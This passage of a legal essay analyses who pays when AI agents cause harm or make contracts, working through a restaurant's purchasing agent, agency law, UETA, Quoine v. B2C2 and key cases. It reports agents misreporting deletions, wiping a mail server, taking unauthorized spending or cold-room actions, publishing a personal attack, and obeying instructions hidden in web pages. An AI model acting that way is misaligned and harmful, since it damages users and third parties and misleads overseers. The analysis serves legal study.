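Existing law offers the butcher some help, but not enough. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a man driving for his employer negligently injured his wife. New York law did not let her sue her husband, but the state's highest court let her sue his employer. An employer can therefore be liable for an act even when the victim cannot sue the person who did it. But the husband had broken a duty to drive carefully. Under the Restatement, a principal is also liable for some acts that would have been torts if the principal had done them, even if the agent committed no tort. But this rule covers only acts the principal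 authorized or later ratified, and nobody at the restaurant authorized the agent to change the cold room's settings.

One response is to keep treating the program as an instrument. DeMott rejects any comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic, so the restaurant would lose that defense. But this approach attributes only the program's act to the restaurant, so the butcher would still have to show that the restaurant was careless with its AI agent, unless a rule of strict liability applied. Similarly, when a restaurant's oven catches fire and damages the shop next door, the neighbor usually has to show that the restaurant maintained the oven badly or that the manufacturer sold a defective one.

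### Extending the employer rule by analogy

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would instead treat AI systems as agents that can never pay damages, and would hold the humans behind them liable without proof of fault. Calling a system an agent in this sense gives it no rights or duties. Lior relies on the usual reasons for making employers pay: they can choose and train their workers carefully, buy insurance, and compensate victims whom the worker could not. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, similarly argues that agency law keeps people who act through others from escaping the consequences of their choices.

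Lior considers two ways to identify the principal. Israel's agency statute focuses on the mission, so the principal would be whoever sent the system to do the task. The American approach focuses on control, and Lior prefers it because an AI system provides a continuing service rather than performing a single task. Under that approach, a court would ask who could best monitor, supervise and direct the system. Lior expects this to be the designer or manufacturer more often while a technology is new, and the owner or operator more often as its use spreads.

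Suppose a shopping mall's security robot runs over a small child. If the mall owns the robot and chooses its route, Lior would usually treat the mall as the principal. If the designer knew the robot was malfunctioning and failed to update its software, the designer would be a principal too. Each would be liable for the full loss, so the child's family could collect it from either. If a hacker had taken over the robot, the hacker would be the principal in theory, but Lior would hold the designer or manufacturer liable because hackers are hard to find.

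Lior also removes the limit on scope. A human employee can leave work to pursue a private life, but an AI system exists only to serve its principal, so Lior concludes that nothing it does can fall outside the principal's liability. The danger is "excessive loyalty", in which a system takes bizarre or extreme measures to complete its task. What the purchasing agent did to the cold room fits that description.

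The argument depends on the system having one purpose and skills built for it, which described AI better in 2020 than it does now. A general-purpose agent reads text from strangers and may follow instructions hidden in it. If a supplier's web page contained a command to email the restaurant's customer list to a rival, an agent that obeyed would not be serving the restaurant. Lior's treatment of hacking suggests that the manufacturer should pay in such a case, so the user would not be responsible for everything the agent does.

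A larger gap in the analogy is the lack of a test for when an AI agent has acted wrongly. An employer does not pay for every injury that an employee causes. If a child runs under the wheels of a delivery driver who is taking every reasonable precaution, the driver has committed no tort and the employer owes nothing. Lior recognizes that software cannot commit a tort, and therefore calls the human principal's liability primary instead of vicarious, a difference that can affect insurance coverage. But without a way to judge the software's conduct, a business could owe more for software than for a person who did the same job equally well. Lior recommends strict liability even to readers who reject the analogy.

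Whether an objective standard can supply the missing test depends on whose conduct the court measures. Under Ayres and Balkin's version, the court mainly considers whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. A court could instead compare the agent's conduct with that of a competent person in the same job and make the business pay whenever the agent fell short. The butcher would then have the same claim as against a human buyer's employer, without proving that the restaurant set up its software badly. This comparison works for tasks that people already do, such as buying food, but is less useful for jobs that no human could do, such as checking thousands of suppliers' prices every minute.

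### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its software tells a customer. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It said customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that correctly said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused the application.

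Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

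The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not apply the employer rule. It treated the chatbot as one of the airline's tools and held the airline liable for its own negligent misrepresentation. But Moffatt did not need evidence of how the airline had tested the chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the wrong answer was enough to establish a lack of reasonable care. A business that cannot show what precautions it took may therefore face something close to strict liability under negligence law.

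The butcher's position is weaker than Moffatt's, because Moffatt was a customer who relied on information the airline offered to customers, while the butcher had no dealings with the restaurant and did not rely on anything its agent wrote.

### Workday's hiring software

Workday sells software that helps employers choose among job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). He alleges that employers using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in one case less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night.

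Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and define the term to include an employer's agents. Workday argued that it only sold tools that its customers configured. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She reasoned that treating software decisions differently from human ones could gut the discrimination laws. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue disparate impact, a theory under which a practice can be unlawful, even without intent, because it disproportionately harms a protected group.

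The alleged agent in the ruling is Workday, not its software. As a company, Workday can agree to act for others and owe duties. Lin's theory makes the agent liable to the outsider, whereas respondeat superior makes the employer liable. Her theory would therefore help the butcher more against the vendor than against the restaurant, and only if another statute extended liability to agents in the same way. Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

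Mobley's case has survived several more challenges. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that she later rejected Workday's argument that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 she let claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools there. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page shows that in early July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age-law question.

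The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed certification of classes that could include millions of people and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's arguments. Workday says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not.

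Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she accepts the job-by-job argument, the agency theory will remain available, but few applicants could afford to prove it on their own.

### Are AI agents ready to be legal agents?

Some scholars find agency law useful without wanting to turn software into a legal agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it to identify problems that arise whenever one party acts for another. Suppose a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It isn't clear which methods the user has authorized, when the agent should report back or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

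Desai and Riedl (*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software, and treat it instead as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They place much of their confidence in application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program asks another to do something. For example, a wholesaler's server can refuse an order that is too large, whatever the buyer's agent requests. They would also train models to respect a user's interests as a loyal human agent should. Server limits would help with the order for 4,000 crates, but they would not necessarily have protected the cold room, because the agent had a working login and a server that checked only the password would have accepted the command.

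Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, are more skeptical. They argue that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while an AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the application, the providers of its tools and the user. They also argue that AI agents cannot meet four duties that human agents owe:

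- Loyalty requires the agent to put the principal first. In one test of 23 language models in shopping tasks, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
- Disclosure requires the agent to report accurately. One AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted some names when they were still in its session's text.
- Care requires competence. Another agent reset an entire mail server in order to delete one email.
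- Obedience requires the agent to follow lawful instructions from the right person. Agents have accepted commands from strangers using a copied display name.

Liability can't deter the software either, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

These are good reasons for a business to be cautious about delegating work to an AI agent, but most of them don't help the restaurant against the butcher. The four duties protect the principal, not third parties like the butcher. A disloyal or incompetent human employee can still make an employer liable, and many such claims arise from incompetence. Employer liability also doesn't depend on deterring the employee, since it gives the employer a reason to prevent harm too. Cheong and colleagues accept this part of the rule's logic and agree that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk.

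Their point about several masters is harder to answer. Under the Restatement, an agent can have coprincipals and can appoint subagents, but both arrangements require someone to make an appointment. A developer that trains a model for millions of customers has not agreed to act for the restaurant, and the restaurant has no say in the training. A court applying Lior's control test might conclude that the restaurant, the vendor and the developer each controlled something relevant.

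Cheong and colleagues also doubt that courts can apply the scope-of-employment test to software, because courts often consider human failings, such as drunkenness or personal motives, that an AI agent does not have. Lior argues instead that software is always within scope because it has no purposes of its own. The Restatement's wording supports Lior, since it places an act outside the scope only when the employee was not trying to serve the employer. But the drafters wrote that exception for people with private purposes, and the test would no longer limit liability if every act by an AI agent passed it.

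### Using the log to choose the rule

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that the interaction between a user and an AI agent should determine which existing rule applies. The framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans fit together, they respond to each other and both know this. Yao does not claim that AI agents share plans in this full sense. Users often treat them as if they did, however, and harm can follow when the agent's steps stop matching what the user had in mind. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

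- In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a text editor. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In collaborative planning, the person may set the goal while the agent chooses the means, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. Alternatively, the agent gives advice and the person acts on it, like a professional relying on a consultant.
- In autonomous drift, the agent substitutes a new goal without checking with the user. Yao compares this to a frolic, so the user is no longer liable and the developer faces strict liability for a defective design.

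A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, from the log of instructions, tool calls and approvals. It would ask whether a human had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. An unauthorized step that still serves the user's goal counts as collaborative planning, and a step counts as drift only if it pursues a new goal.

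Yao applies this to four incidents, drawing on press reports, complaints and court orders. In one, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He could not pay and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classifies the sponsorship as an unauthorized means to an authorized end. The developer or deployer could be liable if the system had no spending cap or approval step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it general authority to pay.

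In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended them after others questioned whether they existed. The software gave advice and the lawyers acted on it. Yao would hold the lawyers mainly responsible if the product had carried a warning to check its citations, but might make the developer share liability if the product had presented invented sources as real.

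The third case draws on lawsuits against Character Technologies, which runs chatbot companions. In Yao's version, a chatbot gradually begins, unprompted, to encourage self-harm in a vulnerable user. Yao calls this "drift" and would hold the developer strictly liable. But the comparison with a frolic adds little here, because the frolic rule protects an employer from a stranger's claim, and the victim in this case is the user.

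The last incident is closer to the restaurant's false email about the butcher. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, submit code and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. Yao would treat the original assignment as collaborative planning and the attack as drift. The incident also raises the question of why no human had to approve the post before it was published. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom it had knowingly given the agent and whether it had ignored warning signs.

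To prevent such cases, Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent should ask for approval before any irreversible, costly or legally significant step, show how uncertain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. A court could hold any gap in the log against the company that controlled it. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may start clicking "approve" out of habit.

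The framework's weakest part is the comparison with an independent contractor. Under the Restatement, the test is whether the principal has the right to control how the work is done, even if it never uses that right. A user can often limit an agent's tools, require approval for each step and stop it halfway through, which is more control than most employers have over their staff. A contractor is also a separate business that the victim can sue. Yao puts the developer or deployer in the contractor's place, but if the deployer is also the user, as the restaurant is, the comparison doesn't determine whether the deployer has to pay.

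Treating drift as a frolic also contradicts DeMott, who regards drift as an ordinary malfunction. In California, that treatment could conflict with the new law against blaming an AI system's autonomy, because a business that says its agent acted on its own comes very close to doing that. The business could still dispute causation or foreseeability.

### The spoiled meat

Suppose a human buyer had used the wholesaler's login and spoiled the butcher's $90,000 of goods. The buyer would have been at least negligent, because a careful buyer would have asked what else was in the room. The restaurant would argue that its buyer's job was to order food, not to operate another company's refrigeration. That argument would be strongest in the many states that still use an older version of the scope test, which asks whether the act was of the kind the employee was hired to perform.

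The butcher would reply that the buyer was trying to make room for the restaurant's order. Under the current Restatement, an act that serves the employer in this way is hard to describe as an independent course of conduct. The restaurant might still be liable even if it had forbidden staff to use other people's passwords, since employers can be liable for acts they have prohibited.

Some courts go further and hold an employer liable even when the worker's act served no purpose of the employer. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard seaman returning to his ship turned wheels on the wall of a drydock, which flooded the dock's tanks. The ship slid and damaged the dock. An appeals court made the government pay because some damage by returning sailors was a foreseeable risk of the operation. The human buyer's case is easier because the buyer was at least working,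 so the employer would probably pay.

The AI agent performed the same act for the same apparent reason. Its log should contain a chain of steps from the employee's request for crates to the change in the cold room. The agent had already ordered too many crates and was making room for an order that nobody wanted, but that was a mistake in carrying out the task, not a new goal. Under Yao's sorting rule, the change would be an unauthorized means within collaborative planning, and the missing approval step would favor holding the vendor or developer liable. The restaurant might share the loss if it had knowingly given the agent broad access.

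Lior would make the restaurant pay, perhaps together with the vendor, if the restaurant had enough control over the agent. A court would reach the same result if it judged the agent as it would a competent buyer, because no competent buyer would change another company's cold room without asking. Both approaches would require courts to extend the employer rule to software.

If the court keeps to the instrument rule, the butcher has to prove that the restaurant itself was careless. The butcher could try to show that the restaurant connected the agent to shared files it didn't need for buying food, switched off an approval step to save time, or had seen the agent use other people's logins before. If the restaurant had bought a reputable product, followed the vendor's instructions and limited the agent's access, it could avoid paying for the meat. An employer who took the same care with a human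 buyer would probably still owe the $90,000.

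## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract?

A restaurant that chose and supervised its software carefully might avoid paying for the spoiled meat, but it must still pay the wholesaler for 4,000 crates if it agreed to buy them. The restaurant will argue that its employee asked for only 400. A contract requires an offer from one side and an acceptance from the other. For most of the history of contract law, people made both, but here two programs did.

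AI agents now make ordinary purchases too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes a checkout inside OpenAI's chatbot and an Amazon feature that buys from other merchants' websites for a customer. The law governing these purchases is more than 25 years old.

### The US statutes on electronic agents

Most of the relevant US law comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted this 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Its drafters wanted to stop courts from rejecting contracts just because they were electronic, and they stressed that it leaves the ordinary rules of contract in place. UETA applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

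UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent fits this definition easily. In official comments that courts use as a guide, UETA's drafters call an electronic agent a tool, much as agency law does. They hold whoever uses it responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own.

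Under Section 9, an electronic record, such as a purchase order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. For example, if a computer is programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information, the order is the owner's, just as it would be if an employee had typed it with permission.

Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. This removes the objection that nobody intended the contract. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

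The drafters assumed that programs could act only within preset instructions, but they thought this might change during UETA's useful life. Quoting Allen and Widdison's 1996 article *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, they imagined computers that could learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. They left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" in light of such abilities, but did not say what the result should be. A court could hold that a learning program is still an electronic agent and its user is still bound, or that at some point a program is no longer comparable to a tool. The first reading fits the text better, because the definition does not require a program to be predictable, and a business that runs an unpredictable program is still using it.

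Congress passed a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not explain what makes an action attributable, so that depends on other law, usually section 9 of UETA. Because of this condition, E-SIGN does not make the restaurant a party to the contract if a thief steals its password and uses his own AI agent to buy something.

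### Malfunctions, hijackings and surprises

These statutes' drafters had to decide what should happen if a user blamed the software. The program might have malfunctioned, been hijacked, or done something nobody could have predicted.

The National Conference produced two different answers in 1999. One was the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which covered software licenses and similar deals. Under the act, anyone who chose to use an electronic agent was bound by what the agent did, but courts were expressly allowed to grant relief if fraud or an electronic mistake had produced the contract. The proposal was controversial, and only Virginia and Maryland enacted it.

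UETA has no general defense of this kind. Its drafters treated hijacking as a matter of proof. A seller must show that the order was the buyer's act, and evidence that the buyer's passwords and codes were working helps rebut a claim that a hacker intervened. That evidence is less useful if a supplier hides a command in its web page telling the restaurant's agent to buy more, and the agent obeys, because the order comes from the restaurant's real account with the right password. The restaurant would probably have to admit that the order was its own and argue that the supplier obtained it by fraud.

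For malfunctions and other errors, section 10 provides three routes:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.
- If an individual makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, and had no chance to prevent or correct it, the individual can undo the transaction. They must report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it.
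- In every other case, the outcome depends on other law, including the law of mistake, and on the parties' contract.

The individual's right to undo an error gives online shops a reason to show customers a confirmation screen. A shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

A customer whose own AI agent buys 100 mugs instead of one cannot count on this right to cancel the order. Section 10 of UETA applies only when an individual makes the error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The drafters' comments call an electronic agent's own mistake a "system error", which falls under one of the other two routes. Some commentators read the section more broadly. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, written for Stanford's legal technology center, say that customers can reverse a purchase if their shopping assistant gave them no way to prevent or correct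 the error, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads the provision in much the same way. A vendor should still let customers review purchases.

### The United Nations texts

The UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts resembles UETA on both points. Under article 12, a contract can be valid even if no human reviewed what the automated systems did. Article 14 lets a person withdraw an input error, such as a mistyped quantity, if the other side's system offered no chance to correct it. Neither article helps a business whose own system makes the mistake.

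According to a guide by UNCITRAL (2025), the UN body for international trade law, the convention's drafters considered the idea that a business should not bear the risk of messages that its system produced in a way it could not reasonably have anticipated. The convention contains no such rule, but UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, includes one. The Model Law is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it.

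The model law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Several companies may have been involved with the system, so the guide suggests looking at who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. An unexpected result alone does not prevent an action from being attributed to the user.

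Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this rule. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL's guide applies the article to programming errors, outside interference and systems that work as designed but still produce unexpected results. The parties can agree to exclude the article.

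The outcome depends largely on how broadly a court describes what was unexpected. Every business that uses an AI agent can expect it to make some mistakes, and if that were enough to fail the first condition, article 8 would protect almost nobody. Under the guide, courts should consider the particular action at the time the system carried it out, which supports a narrower description. A restaurant that has told its agent to buy 400 crates could not reasonably expect an order for 4,000.

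### Quoine v. B2C2

The best-known case about a mistake in a contract between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers that kept the market going. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords without making the necessary changes to its trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the exchange ran short of offers.

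By April 19 the shortage had distorted the exchange's calculations. Its software calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which came from a trading company called B2C2. B2C2's program normally calculated prices from other offers on the exchange, but when there were too few it used a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director who had designed almost all of the company's software, had included the fallback so that the program would keep running.

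The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, so the two traders paid around 250 times that. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of a unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one side. Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible set of rules, allows a court to set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

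The court ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contract claim. The majority held that the traders had wrongly assumed the exchange would not fail, but had made no mistake about the terms of the contracts, because the programs had produced the prices exactly as designed.

The majority also considered whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. No human at either end knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contracts were formed. It would have counted against B2C2 if Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and had set it to exploit that. It would also have counted against B2C2 if he had learned of the problem before the trades and let the program run in order to profit. The trial judge had found neither. Boonen had earlier reduced the fallback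 from 50 bitcoin to 10, and he had not thought in detail about when anyone might accept it. On the morning after the trades he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority held that what he realized by then was irrelevant because the contracts already existed.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this left out the most important fact, which was that anyone who saw the trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen did know as soon as he saw them. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and would have used equity to cancel the trades. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through software and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

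Mance's approach is fairer to a party caught by an obvious error, but it makes trades less final. He would have limited that drawback by refusing relief once the goods had been resold to an innocent buyer. The majority's test is very hard to satisfy, because a programmer rarely thinks in advance about the particular failure that makes someone accept an absurd price.

### When nobody wrote the rule

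The Singapore majority emphasized that B2C2's program was deterministic, which made it reasonable to treat the programmer's knowledge as the knowledge behind its prices. That reasoning doesn't carry over to an AI agent, because even if a vendor can make a language model give the same output every time, nobody will have chosen that output. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop as such disputes arose, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls the problem of whose mental state counts the "Knowledge Issue".

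Suppose the wholesaler replaces its automated shop with a sales agent built on a language model and tells it to get the best price it can. The restaurant's agent misreads a price list and offers $3,000 a crate instead of $30. The sales agent writes in its log, "Buyer has probably misplaced a decimal point. Accept now." If a human salesperson had written that, the restaurant would have an excellent case. Under the majority's test, a court would look for a programmer who foresaw such offers and meant to exploit them. It would probably find nobody, because the model's developer doesn't know of the wholesaler and the wholesaler's staff have not read the log.

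A court could find a way around this. The majority's test already includes what the person running the program learns before the contract, so a wholesaler that noticed its agent accepting absurd offers and left it running could lose. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which courts would infer a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was deployed, but left the matter to judges. A court could more directly treat the log as the wholesaler's own knowledge, but it would then have to extend corporate knowledge from employees to software, which courts have yet to accept for crimes and torts. Mance's test avoids this difficulty because a reasonable trader would recognize $3,000 as a mistake whatever the log contained.

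*Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, raises a more basic doubt about whether such contracts exist. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to a program cannot show the intent needed for a contractual promise. The argument would be hard to make under UETA, where using the program supplies the intent. It would also undermine ordinary deals made through human buyers. A manager who tells a buyer to get whatever looks good at the market has given a vague instruction, but the stallholder still expects to be paid.

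### The bill for 4,000 crates

Under UETA the restaurant has a contract for 4,000 crates. The order counts as the restaurant's act because the restaurant's tool sent it, and the two programs could form a contract without any human seeing the number. The employee's lower figure does not change this, because the wholesaler had no way to know about it. The result could be different if the wholesaler could have seen a spending limit. The Future of Privacy Forum describes new protocols that let an AI agent show a merchant how much it may spend. If the agent had shown a limit of $15,000, the wholesaler could hardly claim that the restaurant had agreed to pay $120,000.

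Section 10 of UETA gives the restaurant little help. If the two businesses had agreed that the wholesaler's system would query any unusually large order, and it failed to, the restaurant could avoid the contract. Without such an agreement, the restaurant would need the right to undo an error, which section 10 gives only to individuals, and no individual made this error. The employee asked for the correct number and never dealt with the wholesaler's shop. If the employee had typed an extra zero into the wholesaler's website, and the site had no confirmation screen, the restaurant could probably have undone the order. The drafters' comments give the example of a buyer's system that changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000. That buyer, like the restaurant, has to rely on the law of mistake unless an agreed procedure would have caught the change.

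US law is more generous here than Singapore's. Under the Restatement of Contracts, as Stern and Greenwood summarize it, a party can escape a contract because of its own mistake if it meets four conditions:

- The mistake concerned a basic assumption on which the party made the contract.
- It had a material effect that harmed that party.
- That party does not bear the risk of the mistake.
- The other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

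The restaurant easily meets the first two. It assumed that its agent would order what the employee asked for, and it faces an extra $108,000. The majority in Quoine rejected a claim of mistake because the mistake was about how the software would behave, but a US court would not reject the restaurant's claim for that reason.

The wholesaler will say that anyone who uses an AI agent accepts the risk of its errors. Its terms may also make every order final. UETA does not let parties contract out of the law of mistake, but under that law a contract can still place a particular risk on one of them. Without such a term, the wholesaler's argument is weaker, because courts sometimes release businesses from the results of clerks' typing errors, even though businesses know that clerks make them. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a California car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar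 for $25,995, about $12,000 below the intended price. Nobody at the dealership had checked the proof. A customer with no reason to suspect a mistake accepted the price, and the California Supreme Court held that this formed a contract but let the dealer cancel it. The restaurant's failure to set a spending cap resembles the dealer's failure to check the advertisement, although a judge might be less forgiving if the agent had made the same mistake before.

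The last condition is likely to decide the case. The restaurant would struggle to show that the contract is unconscionable, since $30 is a fair price and it would receive the crates. Its better argument is that the wholesaler had reason to know of the mistake. If the restaurant has ordered about 400 crates a month for years, the wholesaler had that history in its records and should have questioned an order ten times the usual size. Although nobody at the wholesaler looked at the order, a court can ask what a reasonable seller with those records would have noticed. Otherwise a business could avoid learning about its customers' mistakes by leaving its sales to software. If this was the restaurant's first order, the restaurant would probably lose, because 4,000 crates might look like a normal order from a hotel chain or a caterer.

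A regular customer that reports the error before the wholesaler has shipped or bought extra stock should therefore be able to cancel. Cancellation undoes the whole order, so the restaurant would have to buy its 400 crates again. If it waits until the food has gone bad, a court is much less likely to help. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law would lead to a similar result, because it also depends on what the wholesaler should have known. In Singapore the restaurant would probably have to honor the contract unless someone at the wholesaler knew of the mistake or had set up the shop to exploit such errors.

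If the restaurant loses, it may owe less than the full $108,000. If it refuses the extra crates, US sales law generally limits the wholesaler to the difference between the contract price and the resale price, plus expenses, or in some cases its lost profit. A wholesaler that can resell 3,600 crates at $28 each would lose $7,200. The restaurant owes the full price if it accepts the crates or if the wholesaler cannot resell them with reasonable effort, which is a real risk with fresh food.

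Businesses that trade this way can settle many of these points in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for a European Law Institute project, which the institute has not yet approved. The restaurant and wholesaler could agree, for example, that a human must confirm any order more than twice the usual size. The restaurant may also have a claim against the vendor under the contract between them.

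### Why the contract rules do not cover the spoiled meat

The same statutes do not let the butcher argue that the restaurant itself changed the cold room's settings because the electronic agent that changed them is the restaurant's tool. UETA applies only to electronic records and signatures in a transaction between parties that agreed to deal electronically, and the butcher had no agreement with the restaurant. E-SIGN likewise leaves people's other rights and duties unchanged.

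Even if a court borrowed the attribution rule for a tort case, the butcher would gain little. The act would be the restaurant's, as under agency law's instrument rule, but the butcher would still have to prove carelessness or find a rule that does not require it. Likewise, according to UNCITRAL's guide, article 7 identifies the person behind an automated action but leaves that person's liability to other law.

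## When does a harmful action count as a product defect?

Product liability is the best-known rule that can make someone pay without proof of carelessness. A business that sells a defective product is liable for injuries and property damage that the defect causes, even to people who did not buy it. The butcher could use this rule against the vendor, which sold the purchasing agent, and perhaps against the developer, whose model is a component of it. The rule does not apply to the restaurant, which only bought and used the agent. But American courts developed the rule for goods such as cars and water heaters, so the butcher would first have to show that software is a product.

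### Is software a product?

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Services do not count, and most courts also exclude ideas and information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the contents of a book are not a product. The court remarked that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

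An AI agent has features of both a service and a product. It resembles a service because the vendor often supplies it by subscription and runs it on its own servers. It resembles a mass-produced good because every customer gets the same software. Its output is text, but some of that text consists of commands that other computers carry out. These commands help to distinguish the agent from the tool in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that a scoring tool for New Jersey judges was not a product, partly because it supplied information and recommendations. A judge still decided whom to release before trial, whereas the purchasing agent's commands took effect in the cold room without a person deciding whether to carry them out.

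The difficulty largely disappears when AI is built into a physical object. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that a Tesla equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, was defective, and assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement distinguishes three ways in which a product can be defective:

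- It has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even though the maker took all possible care. One bicycle in a thousand leaves the factory with a cracked frame.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out makes the product unsafe. Every bicycle of that model has a frame that is too thin.
- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and their absence makes the product unsafe.

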